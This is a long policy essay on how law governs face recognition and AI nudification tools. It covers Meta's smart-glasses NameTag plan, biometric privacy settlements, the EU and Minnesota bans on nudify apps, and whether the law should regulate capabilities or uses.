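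That November the company, newly renamed Meta, shut the feature down everywhere and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, citing "growing societal concerns." The lawsuit probably contributed, but Meta had other reasons. A former employee had leaked damaging internal documents a few weeks earlier. According to EFF, Facebook had also promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019 that it would get consent before running face recognition on users.

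Texas sued three months after the shutdown. According to Fortune (2022), the state alleged that Facebook had avoided the word "biometric" because it would "scare people off." Texas sought up to $25,000 for each violation of its biometric law, and Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in July 2024. The Texas Attorney General described this as the first lawsuit and the first settlement under that law. Withdrawing a product therefore doesn't remove a company's liability for having sold it, which gives the company more reason to hesitate before a launch.

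Meta also paid $68.5 million over face data on Instagram, according to a complaint against the company by Loevy & Loevy (2026). The three settlements come to about $2.1 billion. EFF counts nearly $7 billion, but most of that is a $5 billion settlement with the FTC over a much wider set of privacy violations. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, or $2.1 billion in less than five days, so it could have absorbed the cost of the settlements for a product it badly wanted. But photo tagging was a convenience that brought in no money directly, which made even a modest risk of a billion-dollar settlement hard to justify.

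### NameTag

On February 13, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its camera glasses, possibly that year, so that its AI assistant could give wearers information about the people they look at. Meta had considered the idea for its first camera glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical doubts, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). An internal memo proposed releasing the feature, called NameTag, at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. The memo also recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment," when the groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other things.

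EPIC (2026), a privacy research center in Washington, wrote to Colorado's attorney general the same day to demand an investigation. Three senators later asked Meta for details, and on March 31 EPIC and 63 other organizations sent a joint letter to Meta, its eyewear partner and several regulators, as EPIC reported. Another letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published on April 13, had 75 signatories, including unions and groups that work with survivors of domestic violence. The signatories asked Meta to disavow the plan altogether, arguing that no opt-out or design change could make it safe because a wearer cannot get meaningful consent from everyone in view. Meta's partner had reportedly sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025.

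On May 20 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Meta's glasses. Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* reports that he was asking about recordings of bystanders as well as face data.

Then, on June 4, WIRED reported that code for NameTag was already in the phone app that wearers use with their glasses. Meta had added core parts of it as early as January but had not switched it on, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). The code would have turned each face the glasses captured into a faceprint and compared it with others stored on the phone. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) suggests that Meta may have meant it to remind wearers of people they had already met. But Meta could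 also update the list of faces on the phone, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, so in principle it could have added people the wearer had never met.

Meta released an update without the facial recognition code on June 5. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said NameTag was only a pilot and that the company had made no "final decision on what to do here, if anything." Meta also denied that the timing was related to WIRED's article (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

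Two fathers, one from Illinois and one from California, sued Meta with their children on September 4. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag and its own image generators without the consent BIPA requires. Meta called the suit meritless. A separate case in California concerns contractors who watched footage from the glasses. Hong (2026) reported in *‘Feeding the beast’* that the plaintiffs expanded that case on August 31 to cover bystanders.

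As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have released NameTag or renounced it. It could restore the code with another update.

### Did law or publicity remove the code?

The code stayed in the app after the Times published the memo, after both coalition letters, and for the first two weeks of the Texas investigation. Meta removed it the day after WIRED described it, and the timing was almost certainly due to the publicity. Meta denies a connection, but an unrelated update could have come on any day in those five months, so it would be quite a coincidence for it to come on that one.

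The law probably made the publicity legally riskier for Meta. Paxton had already demanded information from the company, and WIRED's article showed him and plaintiffs' lawyers in Illinois where to look. National Law Review called face recognition in the glasses "an obvious enforcement target" in Texas. But code that never runs computes no faceprints, so leaving it in the app was probably not a violation in itself. This may be why the September lawsuit relies heavily on training photos.

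It's less clear that the law would stop a launch now. Under the Samsung ruling, a company doesn't possess faceprints it can't control, and NameTag kept its faceprints on the wearer's phone. Plaintiffs could argue that Meta still controls them because it can send updates to that phone.

Bystanders also have an uncertain claim. Facebook's Tag Suggestions scanned people in photos who had no Facebook account, and some of them sued. In 2022 a trial judge thought it would be absurd to require consent from all non-users, according to Biometric Update. A federal appeals court upheld Meta's win in 2024 for a different reason. It found that the "face signatures" Facebook computed for these people were not biometric identifiers under BIPA, according to Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users*. NameTag might be treated differently because it was designed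 to save the faces it failed to recognize. Neither ruling binds a Texas court applying Texas law.

NameTag alone can't separate the two explanations, since Meta faced bad press and legal risk at the same time. Products that companies withhold in only a few places are better evidence, because bad press about a doorbell spreads across the country, while liability under BIPA depends on a connection to Illinois.

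### Features that stop at the state line

Several large companies have drawn exactly that line.

| Product | What it does with faces | Where the company withheld it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sony's Aibo, a robot dog | Learns to recognize members of the household | Illinois |
| Google's Nest cameras | Tell the owner which familiar person is at the door | Illinois |
| Google's art app (2018) | Matches a selfie to a painted portrait | Illinois and Texas |
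| Meta's filters and avatars (2022) | Follow a face in order to draw on it | Illinois and Texas |
| Meta's scam-ad check (2024) | Compares ads with celebrities' profile photos | Illinois, Texas, Britain, the EU and South Korea |
| Amazon's Ring doorbells (2025) | Tell the owner which familiar person is at the door | Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon |

This pattern is hard to explain without the law. Meta withdrew its filters one day after Clearview settled with the ACLU, according to Biometric Update, and three months after Texas sued over photo tagging. Meta insisted that the filters did not recognize anyone, but it withdrew them rather than argue the point in court. Plaintiffs still sued in 2023 over filters in Messenger and Messenger Kids, MLex reported.

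The scam-ad check is the most informative case because hardly anyone objected to it. Reuters' *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown* (2024) reports that Meta planned to enroll about 50,000 public figures, let them opt out, and delete the face data after each comparison. Meta left out places where it lacked "regulatory clearance," but the obstacle in Illinois was the risk of a lawsuit, since no agency there gives clearance under BIPA.

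A local rule can bind a national seller, but only within that locality. Amazon made an exception for Portland, which has about 0.2 percent of the US population. None of the companies in the table dropped its feature nationwide because of Illinois's law, BIPA, so a visitor to an Indiana doorstep gets no benefit from it. Facebook's shutdown is the only case here in which a company withdrew face recognition worldwide, and it is also the case where the law's influence is hardest to isolate.

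Glasses would be harder to restrict by place than doorbells, because a pair bought in Indiana also works in Chicago. Meta could have the phone check its location and turn the feature off in Illinois. Wearers could get around that, but most wouldn't bother.

Biometric privacy laws don't make the components unavailable. A doorbell owner in Chicago can still save the video and run it through free face recognition software at home. The only thing I-XRAY's builders needed from Meta was a camera.

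### Portland's ban and the Rite Aid order

Portland's city council went further than Illinois. Since January 2021 it has prohibited private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The ban applies even if customers agree in writing, which would be enough in Illinois. The ordinance has a few exceptions, including one for people unlocking their own phones.

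Anyone injured by a violation of the ordinance can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is more, plus attorneys' fees. If a court counted every day, a store that ran a system for a month could owe one customer $30,000. The ordinance relies on private lawsuits, but violations are hard to discover because a customer can't tell by looking at a security camera whether it feeds a face recognition program. Nobody seems to have won a widely reported judgment under the ordinance.

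The clearest effect of Portland's law may be on Amazon's Ring cameras, which it doesn't obviously cover. Amazon has a good argument that the law allows it to offer face recognition to Ring owners in the city, because a private front porch is not a shop or a hotel. It withheld the feature anyway. For a company that size, the revenue from one feature in one city is probably not worth the trouble of testing that argument in court.

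The pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what can happen without a biometric privacy law. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. It bought the software from outside vendors and built the watch list from its own pictures, many of them blurry. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, ordered some to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

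The FTC used its general power over unfair business practices to bring the case against Rite Aid, which had used the system, rather than the vendors. The December 2023 order imposed no fine, but it barred the chain from using face recognition for security in its stores for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them.

Like Clearview's private customers, Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition before the law required it to. It switched the system off in 2020, when journalists exposed it. The FTC's order prevented Rite Aid from switching it back on, but that mattered only until the chain closed its last stores in 2025. Other retailers could still use facial recognition, though they had learned that the FTC might object if they used it carelessly.

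### The sellers who stayed

A damages award can cost a company no more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it explains why BIPA affects Meta and PimEyes so differently. A seller's expected loss from a lawsuit is roughly

chance of losing × the smaller of (damages, assets)

Suppose three companies could each earn $5 million by offering a feature in Illinois that identifies strangers. The feature would scan two million residents without consent, so damages at BIPA's $1,000 rate would be $2 billion. Each company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing in court.

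| Seller (invented figures) | Assets | Expected loss | Expected profit from the feature | Likely decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large company | $100 billion | $200 million | $5 million | Withhold it |
| Small company | $10 million | $1 million | $5 million | Sell it |
| Small company abroad, where plaintiffs can collect one judgment in five | $10 million | $200,000 | $5 million | Sell it |

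The large company would hold back even if it thought its chance of losing was only 1 percent. Raising damages to $5,000 a person would not change what the small companies do, because they already couldn't pay.

Biometric privacy laws remove the well-known products and leave the obscure ones. Facebook deleted its billion face templates, while PimEyes kept its index and went on selling searches. This is unfortunate in one respect, because well-known companies are easier to correct. When WIRED embarrassed Meta, the company took no more than a day to change an app with more than 50 million downloads. Few reporters watch the smaller face search sites, and some of their operators never answer questions.

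Keeping face recognition out of popular products probably still prevents a lot of casual snooping, though it does little to stop a stalker who already knows where to search. A feature built into seven million pairs of glasses would reach people who would never look for a face search site, pay for a subscription and upload a stranger's photo. If one wearer in a thousand misused it, that would be 7,000 people. PimEyes would exist with or without NameTag, and there is no evidence that it gains customers when Meta holds back, so there is no basis for concluding that BIPA backfires.

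More companies will soon face the same choice. Google and Apple both plan AI glasses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). Google agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over claims that partly concerned face data, and Apple is still fighting the Illinois suit over its Photos app. Both have strong reason to be careful, but a startup that buys cameras from one supplier and rents face search from another has much less to lose.

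### What BIPA costs

Critics of BIPA complain most about large awards to people who lost nothing. Most of the Illinois residents who shared Facebook's $650 million settlement had suffered no harm beyond seeing suggestions to tag friends. The Illinois Supreme Court has let plaintiffs sue without showing actual harm, as the radio station Cities 92.9 notes in its coverage of a suit over Meta's filters. The 2024 amendment to BIPA limited repeat damages but did not change that rule.

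BIPA's defenders reply that the injury is often impossible to prove. A woman whose stalker found her through a face search may never learn which company's faceprint he used, and she can't replace her face the way she would replace a stolen card number. If she had to wait for provable harm, the lawsuit would come too late to help her. This is a good reason for fixed damages of some size, but it doesn't show that $1,000 a person is the right amount for photo tagging.

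The other drawback is that people go without useful features. Public figures in Illinois and Texas did not get a check for scam ads that used their faces. Blind people, the first audience Meta had in mind for NameTag, would probably benefit more than anyone from glasses that identified people entering the room.

Companies can comply by asking for consent when their software scans only the person using it. Meta said in 2022 that it was developing an opt-in version of its filters, and a company that withdraws a filter instead of adding a consent screen is making a choice the law doesn't require. Glasses can also scan bystanders, and nobody can collect written releases from everyone on a sidewalk, so for glasses BIPA comes close to being a ban, even though it is written as a consent requirement. EFF and the 75 groups that wrote to Meta want that result. A blind person in Chicago might reasonably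 want an exception for friends who have agreed to be scanned.

Texas avoids some of these complaints because only its attorney general can enforce the biometric law. No class-action lawyer can collect a third of the money, and the state still got more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois plaintiffs did. But Texans had to wait until 2022 for an attorney general who was willing to use the law. Before then, companies seem to have been unsure how seriously to take it. Google, for example, kept its selfie feature out of Texas but sold Nest's face recognition there.

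## Should the law ban the capability?

BIPA and similar laws left every component of I-XRAY on sale. A capability rule would go further and ban a tool because of what it can do.

A ban on the capability applies before anyone gets hurt, and nobody has to prove each misuse. This helps with face search, because people seldom find out that a stranger has looked them up. A ban also lets the authorities pursue a few providers instead of many users. The ten most-visited "nudify" websites, which use AI to make a fake nude from an ordinary photo, had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Prosecutors could plausibly deal with ten websites, but they could never investigate more than a tiny fraction of those visits.

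The hard part of a ban is defining what it forbids. No component of I-XRAY could both identify a stranger and find their home on its own, so a ban on tools that do this might not apply to any of them, while a ban on every tool that could help would cover cameras. Legislatures have faced similar problems with bugging devices, face databases and guns.

### Bugging devices

*§ 2512* of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to manufacture, assemble, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. When Congress passed the law in 1968, a Senate report gave examples such as microphones disguised as cuff links. Ordinary microphones can also pick up private conversations, but people mostly buy them for other reasons.

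The law also covers software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar, who sold a phone-monitoring app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that nobody may advertise any device as a tool for secret interception, so a shop could break the law by promoting an ordinary recorder for that use.

I-XRAY didn't intercept anyone's communications, but a legislature could borrow the test and ban devices that are primarily useful for secretly identifying strangers. Meta's glasses and ChatGPT would clearly remain legal. PimEyes would be a harder case, because a court would have to find out how many of its customers really search for their own faces.

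The finished I-XRAY would fail the test. Because the wiretap statute covers anyone who "assembles" a device, a similar law would have applied to Nguyen and Ardayfio as soon as they connected the parts. The statute also mentions components, but only to establish a link to interstate commerce. If someone mails a microphone that ends up in a bug, the finished bug falls under federal law, but the microphone itself stays legal.

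### Face databases

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. Scraping is untargeted if the software collects whatever faces it comes across instead of looking for a particular person. Violators can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

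This rule restricts how companies build one component. For I-XRAY, that component is the index of faces, which is the right one to restrict because a small team would find it hardest to replace. PimEyes' crawler fits the rule's description well. The students' own program doesn't, because it opened only the pages that PimEyes had linked to one person's face and built no database.

The ban covers systems that create or expand a database, so a face search company that stopped crawling but kept selling searches of its old index could argue that the ban didn't apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude from the ban collections of faces that developers use only to train or test models.

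The AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). PimEyes sells subscriptions to Europeans, so being based outside the EU should not exempt it. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so it can argue that it has put nothing on that market, even though its database is the best-known product of untargeted scraping. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalized anyone under this ban.

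### Gun kits

American gun law has dealt more directly with products sold in pieces. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to get a license, run background checks and keep sales records, and requires manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. Companies later began selling kits that buyers could finish at home, and some claimed the kits weren't firearms. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, announced the Act covered kits that a buyer could readily turn into a working gun.

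In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against gun makers who had challenged ATF's rule on gun kits. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Justice Gorsuch took as his example a kit called "Buy Build Shoot," which contained every part of a pistol. Someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. The Act expressly treats a starter gun as a weapon, although converting one to fire bullets can take most of an hour, so Gorsuch reasoned that a kit that was easier to convert had to count too.

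Gorsuch admitted that this reasoning has a limit. A heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes enough grains, and a kit can likewise be so incomplete that nobody would call it a weapon. He didn't say where the limit lies. The challengers had argued that the Act could never cover a kit, so a single kit that it did cover was enough to defeat their argument. ATF agreed that this part of the Act doesn't cover triggers or barrels sold on their own.

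I-XRAY's parts would clearly fall outside a test like this, because nobody sold them as a set and the students needed four days and some programming skill to connect them in 2024. But a language model that writes software could presumably do most of that work in an afternoon now, which would make almost any camera "readily" convertible. That would make the test unworkable for glasses, though it wouldn't matter much for a gun kit, which has only one use.

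Lawmakers could more usefully copy the way the Act treats the frame or receiver, the part of a gun that houses the firing mechanism. It counts as a firearm even when someone sells it alone. A statute could single out searchable indexes of faces in the same way. The Act also lets people go on selling guns under conditions, and a face search company could similarly stay open if it verified its customers and kept records of their searches. (Those records would show who was looking for whom, so they would be dangerous in themselves.)

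Sellers will still design products to fall just outside the definition. One company in the case, Polymer80, sold pistol frames with a few plastic tabs left on that a novice could remove in minutes. PimEyes insists that it sells links, not identities, which serves much the same purpose.

Congress has occasionally regulated combinations explicitly. Its definition of a destructive device, such as a grenade, includes a "combination of parts" from which someone could readily assemble one. That wording suits explosives better than software, because few people own a full set of grenade parts for any other purpose, whereas almost everyone with a phone already has a camera, a browser and access to a language model.

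The table applies the three tests to I-XRAY, with the wiretap and gun tests adapted to cover the identification of strangers.

| Test | Glasses, language model, address site | PimEyes | Finished I-XRAY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primarily useful for secret identification | Escape | Unclear | Covered |
| Builds a face database by untargeted scraping | Escape | Covered while it keeps crawling | Escapes |
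| Readily convertible into a tool that identifies strangers | Escape, while the coding takes days | Probably escapes, unless the law names face indexes | Covered |

The tests that cover the finished device apply only after someone has built it. The students posted a video of their device, but a stalker would have no reason to post one.

### Who supplies a nudify site

Nudify sites are also built by combining tools, though they ought to be an easier target for a capability rule than face search, because they do one thing and few people have a good reason to want it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 such services built on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A user with no technical skill can upload a photo and get a fake nude within minutes. Earlier face-swapping programs took considerable expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone*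 (2026), which also summarizes an audit of 20 paid services whose features ranged from undressing a person to putting them in sexual positions.

The model is only one of the parts a nudify site needs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes the others, drawing on Indicator's audit of 85 such sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. Some sellers displayed the logos of the payment companies they used. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving such sellers. Because operators can rent so much of what they need, they may not have to build much beyond a web page.

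Any of these suppliers could in theory shut a site down by cutting it off. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a site for fake pornography with more than 650,000 users, closed for good after a company it relied on stopped serving it. The site also said it had lost data, which may be the main reason it never came back. A nudify site is easier to rebuild, because its operator can rent another server and download the same model again.

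### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites without waiting for a law against the tools. He sued under California's unfair competition law, alleging that the operators violated existing bans on nonconsensual sexual images and child abuse material. By June 2025, his office said ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one company, Briver, had settled.

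That is a good result for one city's lawyers, but some of the ten may only have blocked Californians, and nobody seems to have counted how many returned under other names. Demand doesn't seem to have fallen. Chiu's 16 sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month, while the ten largest sites in October 2026 had 38 million, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

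Chiu's suit supports the view of Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organization that works against online abuse. Offlimits argued that the problem "does not lie in the lack of regulations," since prosecutors in the Netherlands already had several ways to pursue the providers. If so, a new ban would mainly save prosecutors some argument about which existing law applies.

Congress chose to regulate publication rather than the capability. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone, real or AI-made, without their consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Someone who makes fake nudes of an adult colleague and keeps them on his phone has not violated the Act, and neither has the site that generated them.

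### The bans in Europe and Minnesota

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on the tools themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

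Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the law through, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban is outright for apps whose purpose is to undress people, but conditional for every other system. A company may not sell a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make forbidden images without significant technical modification and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble states that companies may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make forbidden images.

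A ban on dedicated deepfake apps alone would have missed the biggest scandal. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make huge numbers of sexualized fakes, including of children (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Lawmakers could hardly have banned Grok outright, because it is a general product with many lawful uses.

Minnesota's legislature passed a blunter law, the first of its kind in the United States, by 197 votes to 1. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or program to let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), an official summary, describes an exception for tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user, so the ban doesn't cover Photoshop. As in the gun case, whether the law applies depends largely on how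 much work the seller leaves to the buyer.

Grok's developer, xAI, sued in July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. According to TechSpot, xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, or $500,000 an image. Minnesota's prohibition is less fair than the EU's to companies with good filters. It applies to anyone who "allows" the use, so these companies could apparently still be liable for the images that get through.

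A district judge refused to suspend the law in September, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then. On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and the law does not appear to have come back into force since.

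Britain's government said in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. According to The Next Web, the government planned to have a ban in place by the end of 2026, but the ban doesn't seem to be in force yet.

### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning the EU ban began, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo had consented. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who didn't exist. None of the ten sites they tested rejected the picture for its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

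This is alarming, though it doesn't quite prove the sites were breaking the law. The ban protects identifiable people, and the test picture didn't show one. A site could in theory accept invented faces and refuse real ones, although nothing suggests that these sites do. To find out, an inspector would need photos of real people who had agreed to the test, or access to the site's own systems. Mantzarlis recommends that regulators get one or the other.

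One morning is also too soon to judge the ban. But the EU published the law in July, so the operators had four months to prepare. Their sites get tens of millions of visits a month, which gives them good reason to wait and see whether anyone acts. National regulators have to enforce the ban, and Germany's has more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to Koever. If the operators are abroad and ignore their fines, the regulators will have the same trouble they had with Clearview. The regulators might have more success with Cloudflare and Google, which have offices in Europe and whose services the sites still relied on in December.

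### The position of open-source developers

At least two of the ten sites sent photos to a model they labeled Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and run it on their own computer, where Alibaba can't switch it off.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, warned against holding open-source developers liable for every misuse of their models. It feared that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The EU's law partly reflects this argument. Koever explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is responsible for it. Regulators must also consider a model's release strategy when deciding what corrections to demand.

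This puts the blame on the right person, but that person may be anonymous and have no assets. Liability also depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". With some open image models, a user could turn off the safety filter by changing a line or two of code. If a court considers that change insignificant, the original developer is responsible for what follows, and releasing an open image model in Europe becomes risky. Otherwise, a developer can comply by adding a filter that many people know how to remove.

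Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, has pages called Spaces where visitors can run a model without installing it. The research group AI Forensics audited a number of Spaces and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. The Next Web argues that bans on apps leave the underlying models untouched, which is true of bans on named apps. The EU's conditional rule should apply to a Space without safeguards, but it is less clear whether Hugging Face or the user who set up the page is responsible.

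### Laws on the most powerful models

California, New York and the EU also have laws on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These laws require developers to assess what a model can do, but they don't forbid any particular ability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest of them must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. I-XRAY and nudify sites fall far below that threshold.

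SB 53 does deal with combinations, but mostly to limit what developers have to consider. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model "materially" contributed. Suppose a specialized chemistry program did the difficult part of designing a poison and a language model only passed files between programs. The language model's developer could say the model's contribution was immaterial, much as Meta said of its glasses. The exclusion is sensible for a model that merely formatted a report, but in a long chain each supplier may be able to describe its step as minor.

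New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The EU pays the most attention to tools. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model and reduce any risks found. When the European Commission decides whether other models belong in this category, it considers the tools they can access, among other factors. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice should also consider a model's access to other AI systems. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to Cooley.

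A developer can follow all of these laws and still miss I-XRAY. It would probably test its model with web search and code execution, which it supplies itself, but would be much less likely to test it with a stranger's PimEyes subscription and a people-search site. The image models behind nudify sites are probably too small for any of these laws to cover.

### What a ban on face search would cost

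The public would lose little from a ban on nudify apps. The EU's law still allows virtual fitting rooms, medical simulations, nude art that doesn't realistically depict a real person, and fake nudes of adults who consent to them. Minnesota's law may cover some innocent pictures, if xAI is right, but a legislature could fix that with a better definition.

A complete ban on public face search would do more harm, because it would take the tool away from legitimate users as well as stalkers. People use these engines to find where their own pictures have ended up, and victims of nonconsensual pornography have the strongest reason to do so. Journalists also use them, as they did in the hunt for the German terrorist suspect.

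The EU's conditional rule for image generators would also work well for face search. A company that offers face search to the public can easily foresee that customers will look up strangers, so it would have to prevent this or shut down. PimEyes could ask each user for a live selfie and search only for that face. Gobronidze has objected that checking users means collecting more data about them, but a selfie that the company deletes after the comparison adds little to the photo the user would have uploaded anyway. Some stalkers would fool the check with a generated video, and journalists would need a separate exception. The makers of glasses and language models would have no new duties.

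Like BIPA, the rule would bind only the companies that a government can reach, so a foreign engine that ignored it would become more valuable to stalkers. A stalker could also build an index of one town's faces, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did, but he would have to collect the photos himself and would probably miss anyone who was only passing through.

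## Should the law punish the use?

A ban on selling face search would not cover a stalker who builds his own index of faces, but a law against using face search to identify strangers would. That law would still let Meta sell smart glasses and let a blind person use the same software to recognize friends who had agreed to it.

Rules about use also tend to outlast particular technologies. California made stalking a crime in 1990, and prosecutors have since used stalking laws against people who tracked their victims with GPS devices and phone spyware, neither of which the legislators had to predict.

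### The case for regulating applications

Many people in the AI industry want laws that regulate how AI of any kind is used. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, argued in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* that lawmakers should target harmful applications, because a developer who releases an open model "cannot control how someone else might use it." Willison (2024) quotes a similar argument from Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, who compares model developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators. Howard expects that only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could afford to make general-purpose tools if the law held the makers liable for every misuse.

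The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the same point about competition in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm invests in AI startups so, like Ng, it has an interest in the answer. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is more skeptical of AI, also favors regulating applications, according to *How should AI be regulated?*, an essay on California's failed 2024 AI safety bill.

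The argument applies well to Meta and the developer of I-XRAY's language model, because neither could tell what the students were doing, but it applies poorly to PimEyes, which could refuse a search.

Howard wants strict rules for AI in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where the user is usually a hospital, a police department or a utility. These organizations are easy to locate and they keep records, whereas a man wearing camera glasses on a train may leave no record that anyone would think to check.

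Some campaigners therefore want to regulate the product as well. In *Big Brother is watching* (2026), the German group HateAid announced a criminal complaint against Meta, its eyewear partners and several retailers. It wants Germany to ban sales of one model of the glasses and to require designs that prevent secret filming. German law already bans recording devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording. But the responsible agency has so far seen no grounds for banning smart glasses, according to Nicolaus's *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (2026).

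### What American law says about identifying a stranger

No general American law forbids a private person from finding out who a stranger is. The closest laws cover what that person does after identifying the stranger.

The federal stalking statute, section 2261A of Title 18, requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch them for one of those purposes. It also requires a "course of conduct," meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The conduct must make the victim reasonably fear death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Someone who looks up a fellow passenger once, out of curiosity, has not committed this crime.

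Doxxing laws mostly cover publication, so a stalker who keeps an address to himself usually doesn't violate them. Since 2024, for example, Illinois has let people sue anyone who publishes their personal information to harm or harass them, if harm follows.

Other civil claims are not much more useful. Riveros Gomez and Spector (2026) write in *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?* that people recorded by wearable devices have "little to no legal protection," partly because most of the relevant statutes require proof of economic loss. A woman whom a stranger identifies on a train, for example, would have no such loss to prove.

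The First Amendment limits how far a legislature could go. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name after finding it in a police report. The Court held that a state may punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information only if the punishment serves an interest "of the highest order." In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it overturned a stalking conviction based on online messages, holding that prosecutors who treat messages as threats must prove the sender was at least reckless about whether the messages would be seen as threatening.

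A ban on learning a stranger's name would be very hard to defend under these cases. It would cover a reporter trying to identify an officer who had beaten a protester. A ban on running someone's face through recognition software without consent would be easier to defend, because the judges in the Clearview cases accepted that a state can restrict faceprints without restricting opinions about who is in a photo. But it would not cover a stalker who got the name from a badge or a luggage tag.

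### The gap between identifying and harming

The table follows an invented stalker who sees a woman on a train and looks her up.

| What he does | Most US states | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs her | Legal | Data protection law may apply |
| Searches for her face and finds her address | Legal, though uncertain in Illinois | Illegal without her explicit consent, if data protection law applies |
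| Walks past her home once | Legal | Usually legal |
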